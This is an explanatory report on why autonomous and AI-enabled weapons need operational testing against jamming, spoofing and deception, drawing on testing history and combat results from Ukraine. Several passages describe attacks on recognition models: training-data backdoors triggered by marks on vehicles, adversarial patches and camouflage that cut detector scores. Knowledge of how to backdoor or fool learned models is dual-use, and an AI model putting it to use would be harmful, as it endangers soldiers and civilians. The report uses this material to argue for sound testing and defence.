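# Why autonomous and AI-enabled weapons need operational testing against jamming, spoofing and deception

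## What is operational testing, and which weapons does this concern?

Operational testing checks whether a military system works for its mission by having typical operators use a production-like version under realistic combat conditions. Governments use the results when deciding whether to buy a weapon in quantity. Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons are harder to test this way because they depend on radio links, satellite navigation, sensors and software that has learned from examples, all of which an opponent can disrupt or mislead. Much of the testing vocabulary comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) defines it in formal instructions.

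### Two kinds of test

Developmental testing takes place while a weapon is being designed. Engineers use it to find faults and check that the system meets its technical specification. They may use prototypes that differ from the final design, and the manufacturer may run the tests itself, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Operational testing calls for the system that troops will receive, or something very close to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), it takes place "under realistic combat conditions and using typical military users".

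Suppose a contract calls for a reconnaissance drone that can fly 20 kilometres out and back. The company's engineers fly it that far on a clear day over an empty range, so it meets the specification. An infantry crew then uses the same drone on their third night with little sleep, while the other side jams the radio link. The picture freezes, the controller shows a warning that nobody remembers from training, and the crew has to work through a four-step menu in thick gloves to restore the link. They give up and send someone forward on foot. The developmental result still holds, because the drone can fly the required distance, but the operational result is that this unit cannot do reconnaissance with it.

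Operational testers judge a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so a drone that flies perfectly is still ineffective if its crew finds nothing with it. Suitability is the degree to which forces can put the system into the field and keep it working there, which covers reliability, upkeep, logistics, training, safety and ease of use. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. The Department of Defense counts cyberattack and electromagnetic attack among the threats to survivability, alongside weapons that physically strike their target, so survivability includes a drone's ability to recover after jamming. For weapons, testers also assess lethality, meaning what the weapon does to the target.

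Suitability testing can reveal design faults that show up in ordinary handling. When the Army tested the Javelin anti-tank missile, independent overseers required troops to carry it a representative distance before firing. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness on a restraining pin, which the Army later redesigned. *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review by the audit arm of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the case.

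### Who tests, and why Congress added an independent office

The contractor tests its own product during development, and the agency responsible for developing the weapon normally runs or manages the official developmental tests. Each military department has a separate agency for operational tests. That agency reports directly to the chief of the service and, as GAO described the arrangement, is meant to be independent of the commands that develop and use the weapon. According to POGO, the law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests so that they cannot influence the outcome.

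The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or "the test office" in this report) oversees the services' operational tests but does not usually run them. Its staff approve test plans for the major programmes, watch the tests and report independently to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. Those reports must arrive before full-rate production, but the Secretary can still approve production after a bad report, and Congress can still fund it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half in May 2025.

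Congress created the office in 1983 after reports that the people buying weapons had a conflict of interest because they also oversaw the operational tests. According to GAO, this led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. Senator David Pryor, who helped write the law, compared the old arrangement to "students grading their own exams" in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), which defended the office against an attempt to abolish it.

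Three months before the law passed, GAO testified that the Defense Department had a shortage of aerial targets and of simulators that could imitate an enemy's electronic warfare (*Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, 1983). As a result, GAO said, the Department was fielding major weapons with "little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities".

The services have never fully agreed with the office about how much testing is needed. In the 1990s, their officials told GAO that much of the extra testing the office demanded was unnecessary, or unrealistic given their resources. GAO reviewed 13 weapon programmes and concluded that the office had made tests more realistic and thorough, and that the services had typically been willing to accept more risk when deciding on production.

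### The rifle and the gun

POGO traces the founding of the office to two weapons. One is the M16 rifle, which American troops carried in Vietnam. Its designers had developed the rifle and its cartridge together around one type of powder. In 1964 the Army learned that Du Pont could not mass-produce that powder to the required specification, and another company, Olin Mathieson, went on to supply most of the ammunition, using a different type called "ball" powder. According to TIME's *Defense*, a report from the period, the automatic rate of fire rose from about 850 rounds a minute to 1,000, a dirty residue clogged the faster-moving parts, and rifles stopped working in combat.

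Acceptance tests, the checks that a rifle must pass before the Army takes delivery, should have exposed this. According to Christopher Bartocci, writing in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, Colt ran them on the Army's instruction with older cartridges that still held the original powder. A rifle could therefore pass with ammunition that soldiers were unlikely to use. After repeated denials, the Pentagon admitted that poor cleaning did not explain all the failures. It ordered a new buffer, a part that slows the mechanism, and the factory began plating the chambers with chromium.

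An Army study made after those changes, *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968), judged the modified rifle basically reliable, but its reliability figures varied widely depending on where they came from. The rifle averaged 1,922 rounds per malfunction in acceptance tests and 296 in a trial in Panama. Preliminary reports from Southeast Asia gave 12,400, which the team distrusted because the figure would be right only if troops at war reported every malfunction. Poor cleaning was also a real cause of trouble, accounting for about 78 per cent of the malfunctions that troops reported during training at Fort Polk.

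In the same study, the M16 with the new buffer was more reliable with ball powder than with the powder of the original design. This suggests that the harm came from the mismatch between rifle and ammunition rather than from either one alone. Bruno and colleagues found that the Army still had no provision for regularly testing the two together.

The other weapon is the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with twin 40-millimetre cannon, a radar and a computer on a tank chassis. It was meant to protect forward troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion and to have the first units ready in about six and a half years, partly by testing less than usual before production. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the trials it put off until production had begun included those for electromagnetic compatibility and interference and for durability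 under battlefield stress. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability*, GAO had already objected to the Army's cancellation of the government's own reliability tests, which it took as a sign that the prototype still had serious deficiencies.

The decisive results came in 1985. In a six-month developmental test, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including those in target detection and survivability against certain countermeasures. An operational test that ended in June was the first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battlefield environment. The Army concluded that the Sergeant York had done significantly better than the weapon it was to replace, but the new test office called it a marginal improvement over other available air-defence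 weapons, ineffective in its mission, and unsuitable for combat because it was not ready for use often enough. The Secretary of Defense accepted the test office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August, after 64 guns had been delivered.

The contract had offered no protection against this. Ford Aerospace's warranty required the company to correct any failure to meet the specification under controlled conditions, but GAO pointed out that it did not cover performance in operational tests, which involve weather, terrain and countermeasures.

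Congress passed the law in September 1983, almost two years before the gun's most definitive tests, so legislators can only have known of earlier test problems and warnings. The Army had decided on production before the law existed. The later episode is more useful as evidence for independent oversight, because two sets of officials evaluated the same weapon and reached different verdicts. It is weaker evidence against haste, because GAO could not separate the damage done by the compressed schedule from the gun's own technical difficulties. By the end, the Army expected the first units to be ready in March 1987, about three and a half years late, though the programme would still have taken less time than the 12-year average of seven other large Army programmes.

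### Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An AI-enabled system is one in which a learned model performs a function such as recognising targets, whether or not a human decides to fire. (A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data.) The two properties are separate, and a weapon may have either, both or neither. Three examples show how they combine:

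- A homing munition may contain no learned model at all. Its seeker can follow a rule that engineers wrote, such as steering towards a radar's emissions. If a crew launches it at a particular radar, people have selected the target. If the crew sends it to search an area and attack whichever radar switches on, it is an autonomous weapon, however simple its electronics.
- A drone with automatic terminal guidance lies in between. An operator flies it by radio and marks a target on the screen, and a learned model then keeps the drone on that target for the last stretch, even if the link drops. The drone is AI-enabled, but a person has still chosen what to hit. It becomes an autonomous weapon if the software can pick a target by itself.
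- Target-recognition software for analysts is AI-enabled and fires nothing. It marks possible vehicles or launchers in images, and people decide what to do about them. Its mistakes can still end in a strike, because a commander may act on them.

Learned models deserve particular attention from testers because they derive their decision logic from patterns in training data, whereas programmers write a conventional system's logic by hand. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that the performance of an AI-enabled system often depends on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. A high score on stored images may therefore be a poor guide to how the system will perform on a muddy road in winter. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with operational performance,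 a problem similar to the Sergeant York's.

The problem is worse when a force buys thousands of drones with identical software, because one weakness in that software can disable all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

### Interference, and the argument for testing against it

Opponents can interfere with these weapons in three main ways. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Deception leads a sensor, a model or an operator to a false conclusion, for example with decoys or camouflage. Crews often notice jamming because a picture or a position disappears, but spoofing and deception may leave every display looking normal. In official papers, "evasion" means a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results.

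The Department of Defense calls an environment "contested" when an enemy is disrupting, denying or deceiving friendly systems, and "congested" when military and civilian equipment crowds the same frequencies and interferes by accident. A trial beside a busy airport may reveal something about how a weapon handles congestion, but testing it in a contested environment requires a red team, a group of people who play the enemy and try to defeat the weapon.

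The case for testing against interference rests on two claims. The first is that operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons must include hostile interference, because results from conditions without interference do not show how a weapon will behave under attack. Any test supports a weapon only within an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which its makers or users claim that it works. If nobody has tested the weapon against jamming, the evidence does not cover its performance under jamming. Together, the claim that a weapon works, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them make up what engineers call an assurance case.

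The other claim is that forces that field these weapons without such evidence run a greater risk that the weapon will fail when a unit depends on it, or that it will strike the wrong target. This claim is directly relevant to the rapid acquisition pathways, which are US procurement routes that skip some traditional steps to field systems sooner. The main one is the middle tier of acquisition.

A commander might accept the claim about evidence but reject the claim about risk. They might agree that a drone's behaviour under jamming is unknown and still want it next month, because the alternative is to send soldiers forward without one, or because people might learn more from a few weeks at the front than from a year on a test range. That position depends on troops being able to notice failures, report them and get them fixed in time, and the figure of 12,400 rounds from Southeast Asia is a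 reason to be careful about assuming they can.

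## How can an opponent turn a weapon's strengths into weaknesses?

Suppose an army gives every infantry company attack drones. The drones work well, so over several years the army trains fewer artillery observers, buys fewer shells and writes plans that assume a company can hit a vehicle ten kilometres away. The enemy captures a few drones, works out what they depend on and finds a way to interfere with it. On the morning of an attack the drones stop working, and the company no longer has the observers and shells it would have used five years earlier.

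A weapon's strengths can become weaknesses when a force depends on them and an opponent discovers that dependency. A force that planned around the weapon can then end up worse off than if it had never relied on it. Much of the damage comes from giving up the alternatives. An army that kept its observers and shells after adopting drones would lose only the drones' advantage to interference, which would put it roughly back where it started.

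The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this a capability/vulnerability paradox. In her account of how wars break out, the danger grows with how heavily a force depends on its new capabilities and how well its adversaries can exploit the weaknesses. CNAS (2016) likewise warned that as American forces moved from "digitally enhanced" to "digitally dependent", the country might have to choose between absorbing a crippling first strike and striking first. According to an Air University paper, an opponent does not have to match American capabilities if it can degrade American forces' ability to use them.

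Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, both former directors of the test office, and their co-author Robert apply the argument to autonomous and AI-enabled weapons in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. They write, "Only testing across adversary-relevant scenarios can prevent our strengths from becoming liabilities." "Only" is too strong. A test can reveal a dependency, but somebody then has to fix it or keep another way of doing the job, and a cautious army might keep its observers without any test. Still, an army that has never tested its drones against interference has little basis for deciding how many observers to keep.

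### What fails, and whether anyone notices

Many small attack drones depend on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. The operator will usually notice when jamming breaks this link. The drone may then return, land, circle or carry on, depending on how it was designed to respond. Usually the mission fails. But if the drone carries on towards its target and a family car stops beside the target, the operator cannot call off the strike. Designers can make the drone less dependent on the link by letting it finish the attack alone, but it then relies more on its navigation and target recognition.

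When a satellite navigation receiver is jammed, it normally reports that it has no position, so the crew or the autopilot can switch to another method if there is one. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one, so the failure can go unnoticed. A weapon flying to fixed coordinates may then hit friendly troops or a village. A reconnaissance drone may pass a false location to an artillery battery, whose crew have no reason to doubt it.

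Target recognition usually fails without warning, whether the model misses a real target or accepts a false one. A missed tank may reach friendly troops, and firing at a decoy wastes a munition and may reveal the launch position. A model that mistakes an ambulance for a military truck can get civilians killed.

An opponent can also corrupt the data used to train a model, possibly years before anyone fires the weapon. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes "backdoor" attacks, in which corrupted training data makes the model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. The enemy could then put the trigger on a vehicle at a time of its choosing, and the model might not detect the vehicle. The committee considered testing for every possible trigger intractable. It recommended protecting the data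 and running a separate monitor to watch the model in use. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it.

The same committee pointed out that retraining a model on data from the field helps it keep up with changing conditions, but that the enemy may have shaped some of that data. Even an opponent who can only read the training and test data, without altering it, can use it to look for ways to make the model fail. The committee thought that ordinary break-ins to software and networks might be a larger risk than these novel attacks, and that strong cyber defences were the first protection against both.

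Links between systems allow one failure to spread. A drone may rely on satellite feeds, a command centre and other drones, in what Schmidt and colleagues call a "kill web". Some failures are obvious, such as two radios failing to connect, but others go unnoticed. If spoofing gives a drone a false position, the drone may report an enemy column three kilometres from where the column really is. The column then appears on everyone's map like any other. The people who fire on that spot may never have used the drone or known it was being spoofed.

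Finally, an opponent can exploit the operator's trust in the model. The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that the tricks that mislead image-recognition software generally don't affect people, so a person working alongside the model may notice its mistake. He would therefore keep people involved wherever possible. But intelligence systems collect more material than people can review, some sensors may discard the original image after processing it, and there may be no time to check. In those cases the operator sees only the model's conclusion. Danks worries most that an attack on the software will corrupt the operator's understanding of the situation while leaving the operator formally in charge.

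Decoys can also make a crew lose trust in a weapon's alerts. After chasing four decoys in a morning, the crew may ignore a fifth alert that is real. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that researchers did not yet understand well how attacks on AI affect people and machines working together.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Ordinary testing estimates how well a system performs over the conditions that its testers expect. Call each condition c, the share of missions flown in that condition p(c), and the success rate in that condition s(c). Average performance, A, is the sum of the success rates, each weighted by how common its condition is:

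A = Σ p(c) × s(c)

An opponent can look for the condition in which the weapon does worst. If R is the set of conditions that the opponent is able to create, the worst-case performance, W, is the lowest success rate in that set:

W = min s(c), for c in R

Suppose a model identifies 95 per cent of vehicles in clear weather, 85 per cent in rain and 40 per cent under camouflage netting. If testers expect these conditions in 70, 25 and 5 per cent of missions, the average is about 90 per cent. But an enemy with enough netting can cover every vehicle, and the model would then identify only 40 per cent of them. Ten times as many test flights in the same mix would make the average more precise, but it would still be about 90 per cent. Reporting each condition separately would reveal the weakness, but only if the testers had thought to include netting.

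Danks thinks weapon designers almost certainly cannot dismiss attacks on image recognition just because they may not occur by accident. Many of these attacks need careful construction, but an enemy has the time, energy and ability to construct them. Armies also have the most reason to send machines instead of soldiers into places the enemy controls, where the enemy has the most freedom to arrange what the machines will see.

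The worst case is useful only if testers limit R to what an opponent could realistically do. If they include everything imaginable, every weapon scores zero and nobody can use the score to choose between them. RAND argues that the Department of Defense should judge attacks on AI by whether an opponent could carry them out in practice and what real effect they would have. Some early experiments slightly altered every pixel of an image, but an opponent is unlikely to manage that with a remote sensor and could much more easily hang up a net.

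At a 2022 workshop, Jane Pinelis of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described testing a model on data held back from its developers, then testing its robustness to natural changes and its resilience to an adversary. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) records her account, which gave her own views. A model can do well on the held-back data and still fail the other two tests.

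Testing in only a few convenient conditions can mislead even without an opponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured how well software detected drones as fog thickened. The lightest fog caused about a third of the total loss in performance, and most of the rest came in light to moderate fog. Testers who compared only clear air with thick fog would have misjudged where detection began to fail. An enemy can exploit that weakness by waiting for light fog.

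### Measured effects on target recognition

Ordinary camouflage can make a recognition model much less accurate if the model has never seen it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on seven of those kinds with and without camouflage. On a 100-point measure that combines naming the vehicle correctly and locating it in the picture, the detector's score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. The score was 54.1 with foliage and 60.4 with netting. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, reduced the score less, to 75.4, although the team could test it on only four kinds of vehicle.

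Stein and colleagues took their photographs of camouflaged vehicles from public sources. The photographs showed real vehicles covered with foliage, nets and other materials, so nobody had tailored the camouflage to this software. When the team added artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, which made up less than half of the drop camouflage had caused. The score on uncovered vehicles held steady.

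These figures do not apply directly to a drone looking down from several hundred metres, because the photographs were mostly close-ups taken at ground level. The vehicles were generally still easy to see, and the difficulty was in telling similar ones apart. A drone also has to find the vehicle, which might make its performance worse, although its operator may not care which type of howitzer it has found. The results also come from one detector and 303 camouflaged pictures.

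Two studies from 2026 tested printed patterns, computed to mislead a model, against detectors that look for vehicles from above. One of them, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. In computer tests, the most effective arrangement reduced the detector's average score for the presence of a vehicle by 85.51 per cent, but a different arrangement worked best outdoors. Testers who used the computer results to choose which arrangement to try on a range might have picked a less effective one.

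Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect when they tested printed decals in the physical world. However, their results could not exclude a success rate as high as 0.133, and their simulation had predicted 0.121. They also compared each pattern with a control of the same size and found that much of the raw effect on object detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle. Without such a control, researchers could credit the calculated pattern with an effect that a plain sheet would also have produced.

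The National Academies committee was similarly doubtful that attacks needing unrestricted access to a model would be practical against a protected military system. But it added that an attack developed on an easily obtained model sometimes works against another model that the attacker has never seen.

This evidence gives testers more reason to start with branches and nets than with calculated patterns. Nets are cheap, armies already own them, and the measured loss was large. However, none of these studies compares the two directly by testing the same aerial detector against both.

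### An invented attack drone

Small drops in the success rate at each stage of a mission compound. A hypothetical attack drone has to keep its control link, navigate to the right area, identify a target and hit it. Each rate in the table is the chance of completing that stage once the drone has completed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its control link | 0.95 | 0.60 |
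| Navigates to the target area | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Identifies the target | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hits the target | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Completes the whole mission | about 0.73 | about 0.15 |

The drone now completes about one mission in seven, down from almost three in four, even though the enemy has not interfered with its camera, recognition model or warhead. Someone who tested only those parts in a laboratory would find nothing wrong.

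Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent, which testers can't confirm if they measured the 0.60 and the 0.30 separately, on different days and across all the drones. If jamming tends to knock out both the link and the navigation of the same drones, as many as 0.30 of them could get through both stages, and about 0.24 would complete the mission. If the two kinds of interference tend to disable different drones, fewer than 0.15 might succeed. Testers can find out whether the failures overlap by applying both kinds of interference in the same trial.

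Whether the army is worse off overall depends on the method the drones replaced. Suppose that method, observers directing artillery, succeeded in 0.40 of missions whatever the enemy did to radio and navigation signals. The drone succeeds much more often than that without interference but much less often when jammed, so the two methods have the same average success rate if the enemy interferes with about 57 per cent of missions. If the enemy interferes with fewer, the army gains from the drones despite their vulnerability.

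That calculation gives every mission equal weight. An enemy who can interfere only 20 per cent of the time may save that interference for a river crossing or a counter-attack, when the army most needs its drones. The argument that strengths become liabilities is therefore strongest when the enemy can choose when to interfere and the army has no other method ready.

### Twenty drones with the same weakness

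If a unit has twenty drones, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of failing from a fault such as a bad battery or a loose connector, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.30 to the power of 20, or about one in 29 billion. On average six will fail, and a commander can plan for that loss by sending a few more.

Suppose instead that the batteries and connectors are perfect, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy has a countermeasure that works against the software on all twenty drones. That countermeasure would stop all twenty at once, a common-mode failure. The average loss is still six drones, so a planner who looked only at averages would see no difference between the two cases. Sending two hundred drones would not help, because the chance of losing them all would still be 30 per cent.

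Using drones with different software and navigation should help, as long as no single countermeasure works on all of them. Attacks that carry over from one model to another weaken this protection. The National Academies committee also raised the idea of "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that a force would keep unused so the enemy could not study them beforehand.

Shared software also lets engineers send a fix to every drone at once. But a faulty update can spread the same way, and Schmidt and colleagues warn of a cascading failure that begins with a single release. The more often a force updates its drones, the less it can learn about this month's software from testing last month's.

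### Four risks of too little testing

Schmidt and colleagues identify four risks of too little testing. The first is failed integration. Each service may show that its own system works, then discover in combat that two systems cannot exchange data or that the connection between them gives an enemy a way in. They expect opponents to attack the "seams" between systems rather than the strongest systems. Joint trials can expose these problems, but they are expensive and hard to arrange, and the services often cut them to save time or money.

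They also warn that demonstrations and contractors' reports can give commanders false confidence that a drone is ready, and that commanders then plan around it. They call this misplaced confidence more dangerous than having no capability at all. That could be true of the invented drone. A commander who knows that it may succeed only 15 per cent of the time under jamming can keep the artillery in reserve, while one who expects 73 per cent may send a company forward without artillery support.

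Troops may instead trust a weapon too little. If they receive a new drone with scant evidence of how it performs under attack, they may use it timidly or not at all. The authors also argue that less testing can slow adoption for this reason. Too much trust can lead to too little when a crew believes the demonstration, loses a drone or nearly hits its own side, and then refuses to use the remaining drones even where they would work.

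The remaining risk is that an enemy finds a flaw in these weapons before their owner does. A force could enter a war expecting its drones to dominate and discover on the first day that the enemy has known for a year how to stop them. Because the systems are connected, a weakness in one satellite relay or radar could affect other systems that had passed their own tests.

The four risks are plausible, but the paper does not estimate how often each occurs. It also defends the office that Schmidt and Guertin used to run. The weight the risks deserve depends on evidence from combat and trials, including reports of AI guidance failing under jamming.

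### Fallbacks and older weapons

A dependency is less dangerous when the weapon has another way to do the job. A drone that loses satellite navigation may be able to estimate its position by comparing the ground below with stored images, or by tracking its own movements, though the error in tracking grows with time. If such a fallback raised the invented drone's navigation rate under interference from 0.30 to 0.80, its overall success rate would rise from about 0.15 to 0.39, almost as high as the old artillery's.

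A fallback works best when it does not share the weakness of the system it replaces. A camera that guides the drone when satellite signals disappear will not help much in smoke, which may also blind the recognition model. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, suggests that radar and a camera are a better pair. Printed patterns hid the boats from camera software in 18 to 29 per cent of images when the attacker had full or partial knowledge of the detector, and in 5 to 8 per cent with a different type of detector. A hidden boat would still appear on radar without a matching camera detection, and the study assumes a check that flags the mismatch. Each percentage comes from only 33 to 37 images, so these are rough estimates.

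Older weapons and their crews can also be deceived. Armies have long used dummy tanks and mock airbases to mislead aerial reconnaissance, as *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) recalls. Danks thinks that AI makes different kinds of deception possible. Researchers have made image software mistake a turtle for a rifle, and he says no ordinary deception would lead an intelligence officer to make that error. An experienced officer may therefore be a poor judge of which tricks will work on a model.

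Automatic recognition may also change which decoys are worth making. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that cheap attack drones, precise missiles and weapons with automatic recognition have increased the need for decoys of "good enough" quality. If a moderately convincing dummy is enough to draw an expensive missile, an army can afford to deploy many of them.

The owner of the weapon can adapt too. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that stripes painted on Russian vehicles can confuse a classifier because they look unlike its training images. He expected any one paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", since engineers could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. How quickly the force using the drones can adapt depends largely on how soon someone notices the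 misses and how long it takes to collect the pictures.

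## What has happened when these weapons met jamming, deception and confusion in war?

Between December 2022 and August 2023, Ukrainian military researchers recorded how often an American artillery shell called Excalibur hit its target. In January more than half of the shells hit, but by August fewer than one in ten did. The researchers blamed the decline on Russian jamming.

Before firing an Excalibur shell, the crew enters the target's coordinates. In flight, the shell tracks its own movements with inertial sensors and corrects its position using GPS. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't choose or recognise targets. But many drones also rely on GPS, and the US Army had already tested Excalibur against jamming, so its test results can be compared with its performance in the war.

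### Excalibur's hit rate

The Washington Post obtained leaked, confidential Ukrainian assessments and described them in an article that the Sun Journal also carried. The New York Times saw one Ukrainian report and heard a description of another, according to its article in The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post's summary of the New York Times account says the study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired from M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. The Washington Post's figures agree with these, but both newspapers probably drew on the same research, so the agreement is not an independent check.

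The researchers relied on people seeing where the shells landed. They cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and that many of those shells landed unobserved, which left the precise success rate unclear. If observers saw only 17 shells land in August and one hit, the success rate would be about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 29 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 55 per cent, so a small sample would not explain the fall by itself. The unobserved shells are a bigger problem if they differed from the observed ones, for example because fog or jamming kept the reconnaissance drones away on certain days.

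The reported costs do not quite fit the hit rates. According to Kyiv Post, the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a little over sixfold. If the price of a shell stayed the same, the fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 per cent should have raised that cost about ninefold. The figures may come from different months or use different definitions of a hit.

Jamming may not have been the only cause. Kyiv Post pointed out that spotters may have supplied inaccurate target positions, particularly the target's height above sea level, and that crews under pressure may have skipped some of Excalibur's lengthy programming. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and Ukrainian officials did not know why. Some of those shells did not use GPS, so GPS jamming cannot explain their decline.

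### The tests before the war

American units in Iraq began firing Excalibur projectiles in May 2007, before the Army had shown how well they worked under jamming. In its 2008 report, *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*, the test office saw "significant risk" that none of the versions would perform as required under GPS jamming. The contractor redesigned the antennas and software.

In developmental tests between April and July 2009, the Army fired 28 of the redesigned shells, 26 of them under GPS jamming. The average miss was less than 10 metres, although seven shells failed to perform properly, according to the test office's next report, also called *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*. After an operational test in February 2010, the test office concluded from both kinds of testing that the shell could meet its requirements against an enemy's countermeasures,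 as long as the crew had an accurate target location.

A later, cheaper version was operationally tested in early 2014. The Army required it to land within 10 metres of the target, and the median miss was 2 metres. In *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the test office reported that the shell was as accurate as required with or without GPS jamming.

Excalibur passed tests against jamming and still appears to have failed under jamming nine years later. Ukraine may have fired the older shells, and neither the Post nor Kyiv Post identified the version. Russian jamming in 2023 may have been stronger or of a different kind than on the American ranges. Ukrainian crews may also have lacked the accurate target locations that the 2010 verdict depended on. Stronger jamming would be a reason to repeat the test as the enemy improves, and poor target locations would be a reason to test the drones and spotters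 together with the gun.

### Bombs and rockets

Russian jamming affected other American weapons to very different degrees. JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided aircraft bomb into one that steers to coordinates. Ukraine began using it in February 2023 and surprised the Russians, but its hit rate dropped within weeks. Bombs missed by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. In May, the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance that was more resistant to jamming. The Russians increased their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest in July, though it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. *Jamming JDAM*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, described leaked American documents that also suggested jamming was affecting the bombs.

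Losing GPS alone should not make a JDAM miss by a kilometre. According to the US Air Force, half the bombs should land within 5 metres of the aim point with GPS and within 30 metres without it, as long as the fall lasts no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position. The worst misses may therefore have had another cause, such as spoofing or a bad starting position. Kyiv Post reported that Western aircraft pass enhanced, encrypted GPS data to the bomb before release, but that it was unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets could do the same. If they couldn't, trials from American jets would not have revealed the problem.

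Ukraine also fired American guided rockets from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher. One senior Ukrainian official told the Post that Russian jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective", while another said that jamming could push a rocket 10 metres off a pontoon bridge and into the water. Kyiv still considered the rockets effective overall. A 10-metre error ruins a strike on a narrow bridge but may make little difference against a large ammunition depot. The Ukrainian assessments did not measure these rockets' hit rate, so they don't show which official was closer to the truth.

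### The weapon that LaPlante sent to Ukraine

In April 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told a Washington conference about a weapon that had failed in Ukraine. A company had adapted an aircraft weapon into a long-range version launched from the ground. To save time, American officials asked only for safety tests. The War Zone's *Have Ground Launched Small Diameter Bombs Been ‘Thrown Aside’ By Ukraine?* quoted him as saying that "the operational testing will be non-cooperative with the Russians", meaning that the weapon's operational test would be its use in the war, against Russian interference.

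LaPlante did not name the weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Defense One (2024) that it was very likely the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), which joins an existing aircraft bomb to a rocket motor. The War Zone reached the same view because no other weapon the United States was known to have sent to Ukraine fitted the whole description.

LaPlante said electromagnetic interference was only one of several causes. He also mentioned the difficulty of launching the weapon from the ground, and the tactics, organisation and training of the troops who used it. He said that soldiers fighting for their lives will try a weapon three times and throw it aside if it doesn't work. Soldiers can therefore abandon a good weapon if its first few shots happen to fail.

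Ukraine received the original air-dropped bomb, the GBU-39, in November 2023, and nearly 90 per cent of the bombs hit their targets, according to the assessments the Post obtained. The ground-launched version contains the same bomb, with GPS-assisted guidance, yet Ukrainian officials called it ineffective. Jamming may have affected it more because it took a different route or spent longer in the jammed area. Still, the difference in results makes it unlikely that the bomb's guidance was weak against jamming in all conditions, and gives some support to LaPlante's longer list of causes.

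An operational test would have tried the launcher, crew, procedures and bomb together, which is where several of the problems LaPlante described arose. GLSDB is therefore the best case from Ukraine for the argument that skipping operational tests raises risk. But the evidence is thin, because LaPlante gave no numbers of launches or hits, and little public imagery of the weapon in use existed when he spoke. The shortcut also saved less time than the word "rushed" suggests. Washington promised the weapon in February 2023, and the first reports of its use in combat came about a year later.

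In March 2025 Reuters reported that the United States was about to send Ukraine versions of the bomb upgraded against Russian jamming, as Diakonov (2025) relayed in *US resumes supply of modernised high-precision guided GLSDB bombs to Ukraine*. Ukraine had last used the weapon months earlier, according to The War Zone's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine For Its Second Try*. Upgrades made after a failure in combat may work well, but a report of a coming delivery is not evidence that they do.

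### Getting accuracy back

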